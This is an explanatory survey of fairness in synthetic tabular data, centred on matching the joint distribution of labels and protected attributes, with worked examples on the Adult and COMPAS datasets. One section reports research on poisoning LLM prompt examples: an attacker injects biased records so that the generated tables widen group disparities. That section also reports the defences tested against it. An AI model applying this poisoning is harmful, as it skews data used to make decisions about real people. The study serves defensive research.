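# Matching the joint distribution of labels and protected attributes to preserve fairness in synthetic data

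## Synthetic data, protected attributes and measures of group disparity

Synthetic tabular data consists of artificial records generated by a model fitted to real ones. Organisations release it when they cannot release the real data, and other people use it to train models that predict, for example, who will repay a loan. If the artificial records misstate how often women or Black people receive a good outcome, the trained model can repeat the error when it is used on real people. One proposed remedy is to match the joint distribution of labels and protected attributes, which means generating every combination of outcome and group, such as women with high incomes, in a chosen target proportion. Matching the total number of women and the total number of high incomes separately is not enough.

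### Why people make synthetic data, and how

*Beyond Privacy* (van Breugel and van der Schaar, 2023) defines synthetic data as the output of a random model fitted to real data in order to mimic "(some part of)" its distribution. The words in brackets leave the maker free to keep some features of the real data and change others.

Privacy is the oldest motive for generating synthetic data. A hospital or shop may hold records that researchers want to use but that it cannot share because of the law or a promise to its patients or customers. A second motive is scarcity. *A Comprehensive Survey of Synthetic Tabular Data Generation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that medical datasets are often small and contain far fewer patients than healthy people. Adding synthetic records where a dataset has too few is known as augmentation. Some researchers also generate synthetic data to remove a bias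 from the original. Synthetic data is not private by default, whatever the motive, because a generator can memorise the original records.

Marginals-based synthesizers are one of a few families of generators. They select some sets of columns, count the real records in each combination of their values, add random noise to the counts for privacy, fit a distribution to the noisy counts and draw artificial records from it. PrivBayes, MST and AIM are well-known examples and differ mainly in how they select the columns. Statisticians have used PrivBayes to publish national figures on live births, according to *Synthetic Tabular Data* (Cormode, Maddock and colleagues, 2025).

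A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two neural networks against each other. One turns random noise into records, and the other classifies records as real or fake. CTGAN is a GAN designed for tables. Diffusion models add noise to real records step by step and train a network to reverse the steps. The network can then turn pure noise into a new record. TabDDPM, a diffusion model for tables, adds the noise to each column separately.

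Language models write records as text. GReaT, for instance, further trains an existing language model on real rows converted to text. Prompting requires no further training. Barr, Rozman and Guo (2025), in *Generative adversarial networks vs large language models*, prompted OpenAI's GPT-4o in plain language to generate tables, which preserved averages and pairwise correlations better than CTGAN's output did. The three test datasets described irises, fish and real estate, so the result has no direct bearing on disparities between groups of people.

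### Labels, groups and the joint distribution

The label, Y, is the column a model is trained to predict, with Y = 1 for the positive label. The protected attribute, A, is a characteristic, such as sex or race, that defines the groups whose outcomes we compare. Several papers call it the sensitive attribute and write S. All the other columns are features, X. A feature that carries information about the protected attribute is a proxy for it. For example, zip code can be a proxy for race (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021, *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*).

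UCI's *Adult* (1996), a dataset of 48,842 people from a US census survey of 1994, makes the remaining terms concrete. Its label is whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. About 24% of the people in it do, and 33.1% of them are women. Women's rate of high income is 0.36 times men's. These figures are enough to work out the share of records in each cell, that is, each combination of label and group:

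| | High income | Low income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 3.6% | 29.5% | 33.1% |
| Men | 20.4% | 46.5% | 66.9% |
| Total | 24.0% | 76.0% | 100% |

The totals are one-way marginals, which each describe a single column of the dataset. The four inner cells are the joint distribution of label and group, P(Y, A). Dividing each cell by its row total gives the conditional distribution of the label within each group. The group rate P(Y=1 | A=a) is 3.6/33.1, or 10.9%, for women and 30.5% for men. The difference of 19.6 percentage points is the parity gap in the labels.

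In statistics courses, "marginal" usually means the row or column totals of a table. People who build synthesizers use the word more broadly. *AIM* (McKenna, Mullins and colleagues, 2022) uses it for a table of counts over any set of columns, and Cormode and colleagues call the distribution of country and sex together a "2-way marginal". A two-way marginal is therefore a joint distribution of two columns, and P(Y, A) is an example. However, people who write about synthesizers often reserve "joint distribution" for the distribution of all the columns at once.

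A claim that a generator "preserves marginals" can refer to one-way or two-way marginals. Data swapping, an early technique that exchanges values between individuals, preserves every one-way marginal exactly but can still destroy the relation between columns. A synthesizer that reproduces two-way marginals may preserve P(Y, A) very well if the pairs it reproduces include label and group.

### Disparity in labels and disparity in predictions

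Three measures of fairness recur in the experiments, and all of them concern a model's predictions, written Ŷ. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, give the usual formulas. Demographic parity holds when both groups receive positive predictions at the same rate:

P(Ŷ=1 | A=0) = P(Ŷ=1 | A=1)

Equal opportunity makes the comparison only among people whose true label is positive, so that, for example, people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one whatever their group:

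P(Ŷ=1 | A=0, Y=1) = P(Ŷ=1 | A=1, Y=1)

Equalised odds adds the same condition for people whose true label is negative:

P(Ŷ=1 | A=0, Y=y) = P(Ŷ=1 | A=1, Y=y), for y = 0 and y = 1

Hardt and colleagues proposed equal opportunity and equalised odds because they thought demographic parity was a poor standard. A lender could satisfy demographic parity by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as it accepted the same percentage of each group. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect predictor whenever outcomes really differ between the groups, whereas the other two measures always allow one. However, both of those measures rely on the recorded label being correct, which is a problem if the label is itself the product of discrimination.

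Researchers usually report how far a model falls short of these conditions. For demographic parity, they report the difference between the two rates, called the parity gap in predictions. Some prefer the ratio of the two rates, known as disparate impact, and compare it with 0.8, a threshold from US employment law.

Replacing the prediction Ŷ with the label Y lets one compute a parity gap for a dataset as well as for a model. The same substitution is useless for equal opportunity and equalised odds, because labels always agree with themselves and both conditions therefore hold in any dataset, however unequal. Someone who calls a synthetic dataset fair without mentioning a model can hardly mean either criterion.

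The gap between groups can differ considerably between a dataset's labels and a model's predictions. Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2020) measured both on the Adult dataset in *A survey of bias in Machine Learning*. In the labels, the ratio of women's rate of high incomes to men's was 0.36 (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.38). They then trained a logistic regression, a decision tree, a gradient-boosting model and a neural network on the data, and the ratio was lower in all four models' predictions. The models misclassified high earners more often than low earners, especially among women. Deleting the sex column hardly changed the result, presumably because other columns act as proxies. These models were trained on real data, so a wider gap in the predictions than in the labels is not by itself evidence against a synthetic data generator.

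### Distances between distributions, and differential privacy

Suppose that a generator fitted to Adult produces a table in which women with high incomes are 2.6% of the records instead of 3.6%, women with low incomes 30.5%, men with high incomes 21.4% and men with low incomes 45.5%. Total variation distance puts a number on the discrepancy. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the cells, and runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap:

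TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y, a) − Q(y, a)|

Each of the four cells is off by one percentage point, so the distance is only 0.02. But the rate of high income among women has fallen from 10.9% to 7.9%, and the parity gap in the labels has grown from 19.6 points to 24.1, although the number of women and the number of high incomes are unchanged. McKenna and colleagues measure the error of a synthetic dataset in nearly the same way, by adding up absolute differences between counts and dividing by the number of real records. For a single marginal with a weight of one, and datasets of equal size, their measure is twice the total variation distance.

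Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence weighs each cell by a logarithm instead:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y, a) log [P(y, a) / Q(y, a)]

In the example, the KL divergence is about 0.002, using natural logarithms. KL divergence is zero only when the distributions agree, and exchanging P and Q generally changes its value. It also penalizes omissions much more heavily than total variation distance does. If the generator produced no high-earning women, the KL divergence from the real data would be infinite, while the total variation distance would be modest. The KL divergence between P(Y, A) and the product of its two one-way marginals, called mutual information, measures how strongly label and group depend on each other. PrivBayes and MST use versions of this quantity to decide which columns to model together.

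Differential privacy is a guarantee about the generator rather than the table. Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, state it for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set O of possible outputs of a generator M:

P(M(D) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ O)

The privacy budget is ε. At ε = 0.05, changing one person's record can make an output at most 1.05 times as likely. At ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, and at ε = 10 it is about 22,000, which is a very weak formal guarantee. Many generators, including AIM, satisfy a looser version that adds a small constant δ to the right-hand side. The guarantee still holds for anything people later do using only the synthetic table, including training a model on it.

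Generators add noise to provide this guarantee, and a smaller ε requires more noise. In Adult, a random error of 50 would change the count of high-income men (roughly 10,000) by about 0.5%, but the count of high-income women (roughly 1,800) by about 3%.

### The datasets that recur

The Adult dataset is the standard test case. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) counts 118 uses of it in fairness articles from 2014 to mid-2021. Its income threshold of $50,000 is peculiar. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) shows that in 1994 this was the 76th percentile of income for the whole population and the 89th for women. Moving the threshold changes both the size of the disparities and how much accuracy is lost in removing them.

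COMPAS, with 81 uses in the same count, holds records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom a commercial tool of the same name had scored for their risk of reoffending. It has 7,214 records, or 6,172 after the usual cleaning. The label is whether the person reoffended within two years, as measured by a new arrest, so here a higher rate of positive labels is a disadvantage. The news organisation ProPublica, which compiled the data, applied the two-year cut-off only to non-recidivists. This error made recidivism rates artificially high, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019).

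The American Community Survey goes to about 3.5 million US households a year. Ding and colleagues built several prediction tasks from its public records, including ACSIncome, which has the same income-prediction task as the Adult dataset and covers 1,664,500 people.

### Inherited and introduced disparity

In the invented example above, the synthetic labels had a parity gap of 24.1 points. The real labels already had a gap of 19.6 points, so the generator introduced the other 4.5. In general, the introduced disparity is the gap in the synthetic labels minus the gap in the real labels. It can be negative, since a generator that weakens the relation between sex and income will make the groups look more alike than they are. The smaller gap may be welcome, but it is still an inaccuracy in the synthetic data.

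Introduced and inherited disparities call for different responses. An introduced disparity is an error in copying the real distribution, so a perfect copy would not have it. A perfect copy would keep all of an inherited disparity, so removing that requires a target other than the real distribution. Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, observe that earlier work on fair synthetic data had concentrated on correcting the real distribution, and they study the generator's errors instead. They measure how much usefulness is lost for each group when synthetic data replaces real data. They count a generator as fair if this loss is about equal across groups, so a generator that is fair in this sense can still reproduce every inequality in the real data.

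The same subtraction works for predictions. Angelozzi and Arcolezi train one model on real records and another on synthetic ones, then test both on real records held out from training the generator and the models. Any difference between the two models' parity gaps then comes from the synthetic data, apart from chance variation, which they reduce by repeating each experiment with 20 random seeds.

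A disparity inherited from the real data may not be accurate. Arrests depend on where and how the police work as well as on who offends, so a faithful copy of COMPAS reproduces arrest patterns in Broward County. Comparing synthetic records with real ones cannot detect errors already in the real ones.

A test of accuracy can also miss a disparity that enters during generation. *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation* (2025) planted a bias, at increasing rates, in the example rows given to language models, then trained classifiers on the tables the models generated. The classifiers' F1 score on real data, a common measure of predictive quality, stayed nearly flat. But the subgroups' true positive rates, which equal opportunity compares, moved further apart as the rate of planted bias rose.

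## Why matching each column separately does not fix the disparity

The hypothetical generator that widened Adult's parity gap by 4.5 points reproduced the number of women and the number of high incomes exactly. The error could have been much larger with the same two totals. Algebra shows how much larger, and how closely a generator must match the joint distribution to get the groups' rates right.

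### The gap formula and the limits on it

Three numbers describe a table with two groups and a yes-or-no label. Let p = P(Y=1) be the share of records with the positive label, q = P(A=1) the share in one of the groups, for example women, and t = P(Y=1, A=1) the share who are women with the positive label. The first two are one-way marginals, and the third is a cell of the joint distribution.

The women's rate of positive labels is t/q. The remaining positive labels, p − t, belong to the men, who make up 1 − q of the records, so the men's rate is (p − t)/(1 − q). Subtracting the second rate from the first gives the parity gap in the labels:

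gap = t/q − (p − t)/(1 − q) = (t − pq) / (q(1 − q))

If the label and group were independent, t would equal pq and the gap would be zero. For fixed p and q, the gap increases linearly with t.

The column totals do limit t, but only loosely. The share of records that are both female and high-earning cannot exceed the share that are female or the share that are high-earning. And if p and q add up to more than 1, some records have to be both. So

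max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ t ≤ min(p, q)

Statisticians call these the Fréchet bounds.

Take 1,000 people, of whom 300 are women and 250 are high earners, and let 30 of the high earners be women. Then p = 0.25, q = 0.3 and t = 0.03. The rate of high income is 10% for women and 31.4% for men, a gap of −21.4 percentage points. Here are the real data beside three other tables with exactly the same column totals:

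| | High-earning women | High-earning men | Women's rate | Men's rate | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible t | 0 | 250 | 0% | 35.7% | −35.7 |
| Real data | 30 | 220 | 10% | 31.4% | −21.4 |
| Independence | 75 | 175 | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Highest possible t | 250 | 0 | 83.3% | 0% | +83.3 |

Comparing these tables with the real data one column at a time would reveal no errors. One table can be turned into another by repeatedly changing a low-earning woman into a high earner and a high-earning man into a low earner, or the reverse. Each swap preserves both totals and changes the gap by 1/300 + 1/700, or about half a percentage point. Starting from the real data, 45 swaps remove the disparity, and 30 in the other direction leave no high-earning women.

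The totals limit the possible group rates more tightly in some datasets than in others. If 90% of borrowers repay their loans and one group makes up 70% of the borrowers, that group's repayment rate must be at least 85.7%. The smaller group's rate could still be as low as 66.7%. A rare label also narrows the range. If only 10 of the 1,000 people had high incomes, the women's rate could not exceed 3.3%, so the gap could not be large in percentage points. But the ratio of the two rates could still vary widely, since anywhere from none to all ten of the high earners might be women.

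One way of drawing columns separately does bring the gap to about zero. If the sex column is shuffled among the 1,000 records, both groups will on average have a rate of 25%. *FairGAN* (2018), an early method for generating fair data, calls a version of this "naive", in which the features are kept as they are and the protected attribute is assigned at random. Occupation and marital status, which are proxies for sex, are still related to income as before. A model trained on the shuffled table can therefore learn the old disparity and apply it to real women, because sex and occupation are correlated in the real population.

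Nobody can recover the true joint distribution from the totals without more information. Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Internal Data*, call a closely related problem "ill-posed" for this reason. Whoever builds a generator therefore has to give it the relation between label and group in some form. *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2025) describes a marginals-based synthesizer that measures every one-way marginal by default and uses half the privacy budget on them. It uses the other half on selected combinations of columns, and a user who wants to preserve a particular relation, such as the one between sex and race, can add it to the selection.

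### How close the joint distribution has to be

Few generators match a joint distribution exactly, so it matters how much error one can tolerate. Call the target P and the synthetic distribution Q, and let δ be the total variation distance between P(Y, A) and Q(Y, A). Write r for a group's rate in the target and s for its rate in the synthetic data. Then

|s − r| ≤ δ / Q(a)

where Q(a) is the group's share of the synthetic records. In words, a group's rate is off by at most the total variation distance divided by the size of the group.

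The proof is short. Let d₁ be the error in the group's positive cell, meaning the synthetic share minus the target share, and let d₀ be the error in its negative cell. The synthetic rate is Q(1, a)/Q(a). Writing both parts of that fraction as the target value plus the error, and subtracting r, gives

s − r = [(1 − r)d₁ − r·d₀] / Q(a)

The numerator is a weighted average of d₁ and −d₀, so its absolute value cannot exceed the larger of |d₁| and |d₀|. No cell can be off by more than δ, because the cells above their targets exceed them by a total of δ, and the cells below their targets fall short by the same total.

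In the 1,000-person example, a distance of 0.02 guarantees only that the women's rate is within 6.7 points of its target and the men's within 2.9. For a group that makes up 5% of the records, the same distance allows an error of up to 40 points, and for a group below 2% it guarantees nothing. A user who wants the women's rate within one point of its target should ask for a distance of at most 0.003, or three records in a thousand. The same precision for a 5% group requires a distance of at most 0.0005, or half a record in a thousand.

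The error in a group's rate is largest when the whole error falls within that group. Suppose the generator turns 20 of the low-earning women into high earners and leaves the men unchanged. The distance is 0.02, and the women's rate rises from 10% to 16.7%, the full 6.7 points that the bound allows. The number of high earners also rises, from 250 to 270, so a check of the income column would detect the error. If both column totals are right, the error has to spread evenly over all four cells, and the women's rate is off by 3.3 points, exactly half the bound. Matching the columns therefore halves the largest possible error in a group's rate for a given distance, but the gap between the groups is still off by δ/(2q(1 − q)), here 4.8 points.

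### Several labels and combinations of attributes

With two groups and two labels, the column totals leave one number undetermined. In general, a table with K label values and G groups has KG cells that sum to 1, so KG − 1 of them are free. The totals fix K − 1 numbers for the labels and G − 1 for the groups, which leaves (K − 1)(G − 1) undetermined. For five income bands and four racial groups, that is twelve numbers. The bounds on t hold for each cell separately, with that cell's label and group totals in place of p and q. The tolerance result also carries over, so the total variation distance between the target and synthetic distributions of the label within a group is at most δ/Q(a).

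Combinations of protected attributes raise a further difficulty, because a generator can match the label with each attribute in turn and still get the combinations wrong. Divide the 1,000 people by race as well, with half of the women and half of the men Black and the other half white:

| | Black women | White women | Black men | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150 | 150 | 350 | 350 |
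| High earners, first version | 15 | 15 | 110 | 110 |
| High earners, second version | 0 | 30 | 125 | 95 |

Both versions have 30 high-earning women and 220 high-earning men, and in both, 125 high earners are Black and 125 are white. Every two-way marginal of income, sex and race is the same, yet 10% of Black women have high incomes in one version and none do in the other. Only the three-way marginal, the joint distribution of income, sex and race, differs between the versions.

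*Representative & Fair Synthetic Data* (2021) raises the same problem for a generator trained on the Adult dataset with a parity constraint. With sex as the protected attribute, the constraint raised the ratio of women's to men's rates of high income from about 0.33 to 0.88, and it had a similar effect for race. But according to the paper, data can look fair for each attribute individually and still be highly imbalanced for the two together.

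To fix this, A can stand for the combination of protected attributes, so that Black women are one group and white women another. The formulas still apply, but the groups are smaller, so the same distance allows a larger error in each group's rate. Black women are 15% of the 1,000 people, so a distance of 0.02 allows their rate to be off by 13.3 points, which is more than the rate itself. Two sexes, five racial categories and four age bands make 40 groups with an average share of 2.5%. For a group of that size, the same distance allows an error of 80 points.

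### Language models that copy a link between group and label

With a language model, a user can easily control group sizes separately from labels by specifying how many records to write for each group and letting the model generate the labels. Pol Recasens and colleagues did this in *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation* with four open models, Granite-8B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B and Qwen-70B. They put between 20 and 100 example records in the prompt and generated 5,000 rows for each setting.

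One experiment with the Adult dataset varied the share of high earners among the women in the examples and kept it at 50% among the men. The prompt required one record for each group every time, so the groups stayed about equal in number. The models still reproduced the link between sex and income. In Mixtral's output, the women's rate of high income rose in proportion to the rate in the examples, while the men's stayed near 50%. The gap between the two rates matched the gap in the examples more closely with 80 examples than with 20.

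Recasens and colleagues then fitted a line for each group, relating its rate in the output to the women's rate in the examples. The slope, which measures how strongly a model responds to the examples, was much steeper for women than for men in all four models. Qwen-70B had the steepest slope, and Mixtral's was steeper than that of Mistral-7B, a smaller model from the same family. Mistral-7B was also less precise, and noticeably raised the men's rate although nothing in the examples supported this. The more capable models therefore reproduced the disparity in the examples more accurately.

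This experiment fixed the number of women but not the number of high earners, which rose along with the women's rate. A second experiment is closer to the case in the table above. The researchers raised the rate of high income in the examples for Black women and white men, and lowered it for white women and Black men. These changes offset each other, so the pattern is not visible when looking at sex or race alone. Granite-8B, the model for which they report this experiment in detail, reproduced the pattern. All four groups had rates of roughly 30% to 50% without the manipulation. The manipulation raised the rates of the two favoured groups, while those of the other two levelled off or fell, and the separation grew with the number of examples. The model's existing disparities combined with the new ones.

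Recasens and colleagues explain this by describing the output as approximately a mixture of what the model would write with no examples and a distribution shaped by the examples, which gets more weight as the prompt contains more of them. If this is right, no setting gives the benefit without the risk, because adding examples makes the output more faithful to them whether or not they are representative.

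They also studied deliberate manipulation. In this scenario several people contribute examples to a shared prompt, and one of them supplies plausible-looking records that link a chosen group to a chosen label. The rest of the 80 examples are real. For COMPAS, where the comparison is between African-American defendants and everyone else, these were the gaps in the labels and in the predictions that a random forest, a standard classifier, made on real data, in percentage points:

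| | Labels, 0% injected | Labels, 30% | Labels, 60% | Predictions, 0% injected | Predictions, 30% | Predictions, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-8B | 13 | 25 | 33 | 12 | 32 | 29 |
| Mistral-7B | 19 | 38 | 43 | 5 | 27 | 35 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 14 | 25 | 41 | 23 | 27 | 43 |
| Qwen-70B | 51 | 72 | 85 | 34 | 43 | 57 |

A random forest trained on real records had a gap of 13 points. Qwen-70B produced a very large disparity even from examples the attacker had not altered, so the attacker did not cause all of the disparity in the table. But the gap in the labels grew for every model at every step, and the gap in the predictions nearly always grew too.

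The usual method of checking one column at a time performed poorly here. Recasens and colleagues measured how similar each categorical column was to its real counterpart, using 1 minus the total variation distance. As the injected share rose from 0% to 60%, average similarity on COMPAS rose from 0.871 to 0.904 for Mistral-7B and from 0.813 to 0.892 for Qwen-70B. The synthetic data had improved by this measure, but the gap in the labels had grown by 24 points in one case and 34 in the other. The numerical columns became less like the real ones, probably because of the feature values in the injected records, so a careful column check might still have detected a problem. But that check would have required a good sample of real data, and people use this kind of generation when they have little real data. Checking pairs of columns revealed more. For Qwen-70B on Adult, the error in the associations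 among the other columns hardly changed (0.108 to 0.116), but the error in the association between label and protected attribute almost tripled, from 0.081 to 0.233.

The defences were tested on three of the models at an injected share of 30%, and they change either the examples before the model sees them or the instructions. Without a defence, the gap in the labels ranged from 25 to 72 points across Adult and COMPAS. Giving the groups equal numbers of examples left gaps of 15 to 56 points, and made no difference for Mixtral on COMPAS. We would expect this from the algebra, because equal numbers change q but do not determine each group's rate.

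A second defence removes examples one by one until the gap in the remaining examples' labels is no more than two points. It reduced the gap in the classifier's predictions in all six combinations of model and dataset, such as from 32 points to 12 for Granite-8B on COMPAS. Yet the labels that the models generated from the remaining examples still had gaps of 5 to 61 points. Instructing the model to balance the labels itself gave inconsistent results. With Qwen-70B on COMPAS, it cut the gap in the labels from 72 points to 6 but lowered the classifier's F1 score from 0.56 to 0.39. With Mixtral on Adult, it did not change the gap in the labels.

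Recasens and colleagues attribute the remaining disparity to the model's own prior and to higher-order correlations, which are relations among several columns that a constraint on label and group does not control. They did not measure how much each contributes, but two results fit the second explanation. When they withheld race from the random forest, the racial gap in its predictions was smaller but still grew slightly with the injected share, presumably because other features acted as proxies for race. And when the second defence reduced Qwen-70B's gap on Adult to 5 points in the labels and 1 point in the predictions, the difference between the groups' true positive rates rose from 9 points to 36.

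Equal rates in the examples do not guarantee equal rates in the output, so anyone with a target for P(Y, A) has to check the generated table itself against that target.

### Who has proposed the joint distribution as a target

The idea emerged gradually from work on removing disparity from data, and no single paper seems to have introduced it. Most early papers described a property the data should have instead of naming a distribution to match.

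Two GANs from May 2018 are early examples. *FairGAN* adds a second discriminator, so that one pushes the generated data towards the real data and the other pushes it towards "no correlation" between the label and the protected attribute. *Fairness GAN* says that ideally the generated outcome "would be independent of the conditioning protected attribute", and trains a classifier to predict one from the other as poorly as possible. Independence and the two column totals together determine P(Y, A). In the 1,000-person example, they give 75 high-earning women. But neither paper presents its aim as a table of shares for a user to fill in.

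Celis, Keswani and Vishnoi (2019), in *Data preprocessing to mitigate bias*, came closer by letting the user set minimums for two ratios. The representation rate is the ratio between the sizes of two groups, and the statistical rate is the ratio between the groups' shares of a given label. Together they cover the whole joint distribution, since P(Y, A) is the product of P(A) and P(Y | A). Of the three earlier methods they compared with theirs, one could control group sizes but not the statistical rate, and the other two could set the statistical rate only to exact equality. But a minimum ratio still allows a range of tables. With the column totals of the 1,000-person example, a minimum statistical rate of 0.8 for high income would allow any number of high-earning women from 64 to 87.

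*Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (2023), a paper about medical images, appears to be the earliest to state the problem explicitly. It describes the problem as a difference between a target "fair" distribution p_f(y, a) and the joint distribution of label y and attribute a in the training data. The paper adds synthetic images to bring the combined data closer to the fair distribution. Its main experiments keep the real proportions of the labels and sample the attributes uniformly.

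For tables, *Balanced Mixed-Type Tabular Data Synthesis with Diffusion Models* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) states the goal most clearly, which is to generate data with "balanced joint distributions of the target label and sensitive attributes". The method takes the distribution of the label from the real data, gives every category of each sensitive attribute an equal share, and combines them so that label and attributes are nearly independent. Users can also choose a different joint distribution. Applied to the 1,000 people, the default would give 125 high-earning women, 375 low-earning women and the same numbers of men. Both groups would have a high-earning rate of 25%, as in the version with 75 high-earning women that reweighing aims for, but there would be 500 women instead of 300. So a zero gap between the groups' rates does not by itself determine the joint distribution, and neither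 do the column totals.

The definition in *Privacy-Preserving Fair Synthetic Tabular Data* (2025) requires only demographic parity in the labels, which either version satisfies. *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference* (2026) describes the target for fair data in similarly general terms, as a constrained distribution that loses some fidelity to the real one.

*Statistical attribute alignment for black-box generative AI via output post-processing* (Jiang, Austern and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that selects from a generator's output so that chosen attributes, which can include labels, follow a distribution that the user specifies. Jiang, Austern and colleagues decline to say which distributions are more desirable. They use "joint distribution" to mean the distribution of the attributes across all the records returned together, not P(Y, A). A user could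 still apply the method to P(Y, A) by defining each category as a combination of label and group. The method preserves the generator's distribution within each category, so the high-earning women in the output would have the same kinds of jobs and education as those the generator produced before.

Equal label rates may not be enough for a fair model. In *Strong statistical parity through fair synthetic data*, Krchova, Platzer and Tiwald (2023) go further. They equalise the whole distribution of the generator's predicted probabilities for the label across groups, so that a model trained on the data gives both groups positive predictions at the same rate whatever threshold its user picks.

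## How generators distort the joint distribution

Most generators are designed to reproduce the real joint distribution. In practice they don't match it exactly, and the error is usually larger for some groups than for others.

Andrey and colleagues divide the errors into two kinds. An approximation error arises when a generator cannot represent the real distribution, however much data it gets. An estimation error arises when the generator could represent the distribution, but the data is too scarce or noisy, or the generator models the wrong dependencies between columns. Both kinds can occur in a single round of generation, and they can compound if people train new generators on the output.

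### Links that the generator leaves out

A marginals-based synthesizer builds a graph whose points are columns and whose lines join the pairs of columns it selects for measuring joint counts, as Golob, Pentyala and De Cock explain in *Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families* (2026). Two columns without a line between them are related in the output only through the columns that connect them. MST uses a tree, which connects all the columns with as few lines as possible, so with twelve columns it measures 11 of the 66 pairs. The label and the protected attribute may not be one of those pairs.

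To see what a missing line does, give the 1,000 people of the earlier example two occupations:

| | Managers | High earners among them | Clerks | High earners among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 60 | 18 | 240 | 12 |
| Men | 350 | 175 | 350 | 45 |

Suppose that a generator measures sex with occupation and occupation with income, but not sex with income. Of the 410 managers, 193 have high incomes (47.1%), as do 57 of the 590 clerks (9.7%). The generator applies these two rates to women and men alike. The share of women with high incomes becomes (60 × 47.1% + 240 × 9.7%) / 300, or 17.1% instead of 10%. The men's share becomes 28.4% instead of 31.4%, so the gap shrinks from 21.4 points to 11.2. More data would not correct this error, because the generator added no noise and both measured pairs are already exact.

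The error is equivalent to moving about 21 high incomes from men to women. This changes the women's rate by 7.1 points and the men's by only 3.1, because there are fewer women. A missing link generally pulls each group towards the population average, which is closer to the majority's. This usually shrinks the gap, but if women out-earned men within each occupation and still earned less overall, leaving out the link could exaggerate it.

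### Small groups and badly chosen links

Even a generator that can represent every link between variables has to estimate those links from a sample. If a label has a true rate r in a group, its rate in a sample of n people from that group has a standard error of √(r(1 − r)/n). For a true rate of 10%, the standard error is 1.7 percentage points with 300 people and 4.2 with 50.

Scarcity also affects which links a synthesizer selects. It ranks links by how much they matter in the table as a whole, so a link that holds only within a small group ranks low. If education predicted income strongly among Black women and hardly at all among everyone else, the synthesizer might skip that link, and the synthetic data would then lose it for Black women.

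Two groups of the same size can differ in how hard they are to copy. *Diverse Community Data for Benchmarking Data Privacy Algorithms* (2023) shows that when a group's features are more independent of one another, its members spread over more combinations, with fewer people in each. Language models tend to produce too many frequent patterns and too few rare values, according to *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026). Generators can also fail small groups by memorising them. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) reports that overfitting is more common for underrepresented subgroups and that privacy attacks succeed more often where overfitting occurs.

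### Separating the causes in controlled data

Andrey and colleagues tested these causes one at a time. They use the term disparate impact for a violation of their criterion that synthetic data should cost every group about the same usefulness, not for the ratio of positive rates. To state the criterion exactly, let D be the real training data, D̃ the synthetic data and D′ₖ real test records from group k. The function f is whatever someone does with a dataset, such as training a classifier, and u scores the result on a group's test records. Replacing real data with synthetic data changes the score for group k by

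Δₖ = u(f(D̃), D′ₖ) − u(f(D), D′ₖ)

The generator has no disparate impact, at a tolerance τ, if |Δₖ − Δₛ| ≤ τ for every pair of groups k and s. In the simplest case, where f leaves the data unchanged and u is a distance between distributions, the synthetic records must be equally close to the real ones in every group, to within τ.

For the controlled tests, the researchers invented distributions over six yes-or-no columns, one of which was the group. They drew ten random versions, altered each to create four settings, and sampled 40,000 records from every result:

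| Setting | Group 1's share of records | Most columns that any one column depends on directly |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 50% | 2 in both groups |
| Fewer samples | 10% | 2 in both groups |
| Higher complexity | 50% | 3 in group 1, 2 in group 0 |
| Double disadvantage | 10% | 3 in group 1, 2 in group 0 |

When group 1 was small, its total variation distance was larger than group 0's with every generator in the main comparison. This was true even of PrivBayes with a very loose privacy budget (ε = 100), although its output was nearly perfect and its two distances never differed by more than 0.01.

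Complexity mattered when the generator was too simple. MST, which cannot represent any of the four settings, rarely produced a disparity in the base setting but nearly always produced one in the higher-complexity setting, in favour of the group with the simpler distribution. GreedyBayes, a relative of PrivBayes without privacy noise, showed the same pattern when each column could depend directly on at most two others. One sentence in the results says that this version can learn group 1's distribution but not group 0's, which swaps the groups, because the description of the settings makes clear that group 1's distribution is the harder one.

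AIM without noise treated the groups about equally in the base and higher-complexity settings, so higher complexity alone caused little disparity. But combining it with fewer samples, in the double-disadvantage setting, produced a larger disparity than fewer samples alone. Andrey and colleagues suspect that AIM selected links that suited the majority but were too few for the minority. If so, the disparity came entirely from how AIM selected links, since it could have represented the right structure.

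Adding privacy noise had no visible effect on MST, whose simplicity already caused most of its error. In the higher-complexity setting, AIM at ε = 1 had a disparity between the groups even though they were equal in size, while PrivBayes did not. At the larger privacy budgets of ε = 10 and 100, a feature of AIM's algorithm made it stop early on these small tables, and its output was less accurate and more uneven than at ε = 1.

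### Privacy noise

The standard way to publish a count privately is to add a random number from the Laplace distribution. One person can change a cell by at most one, so a privacy budget of ε requires noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 14 people at ε = 0.1. A synthesizer has to divide its total budget among its measurements, so a budget this small is not unusual for a single measurement. For example, a total of ε = 1 split equally over ten tables of counts leaves 0.1 for each.

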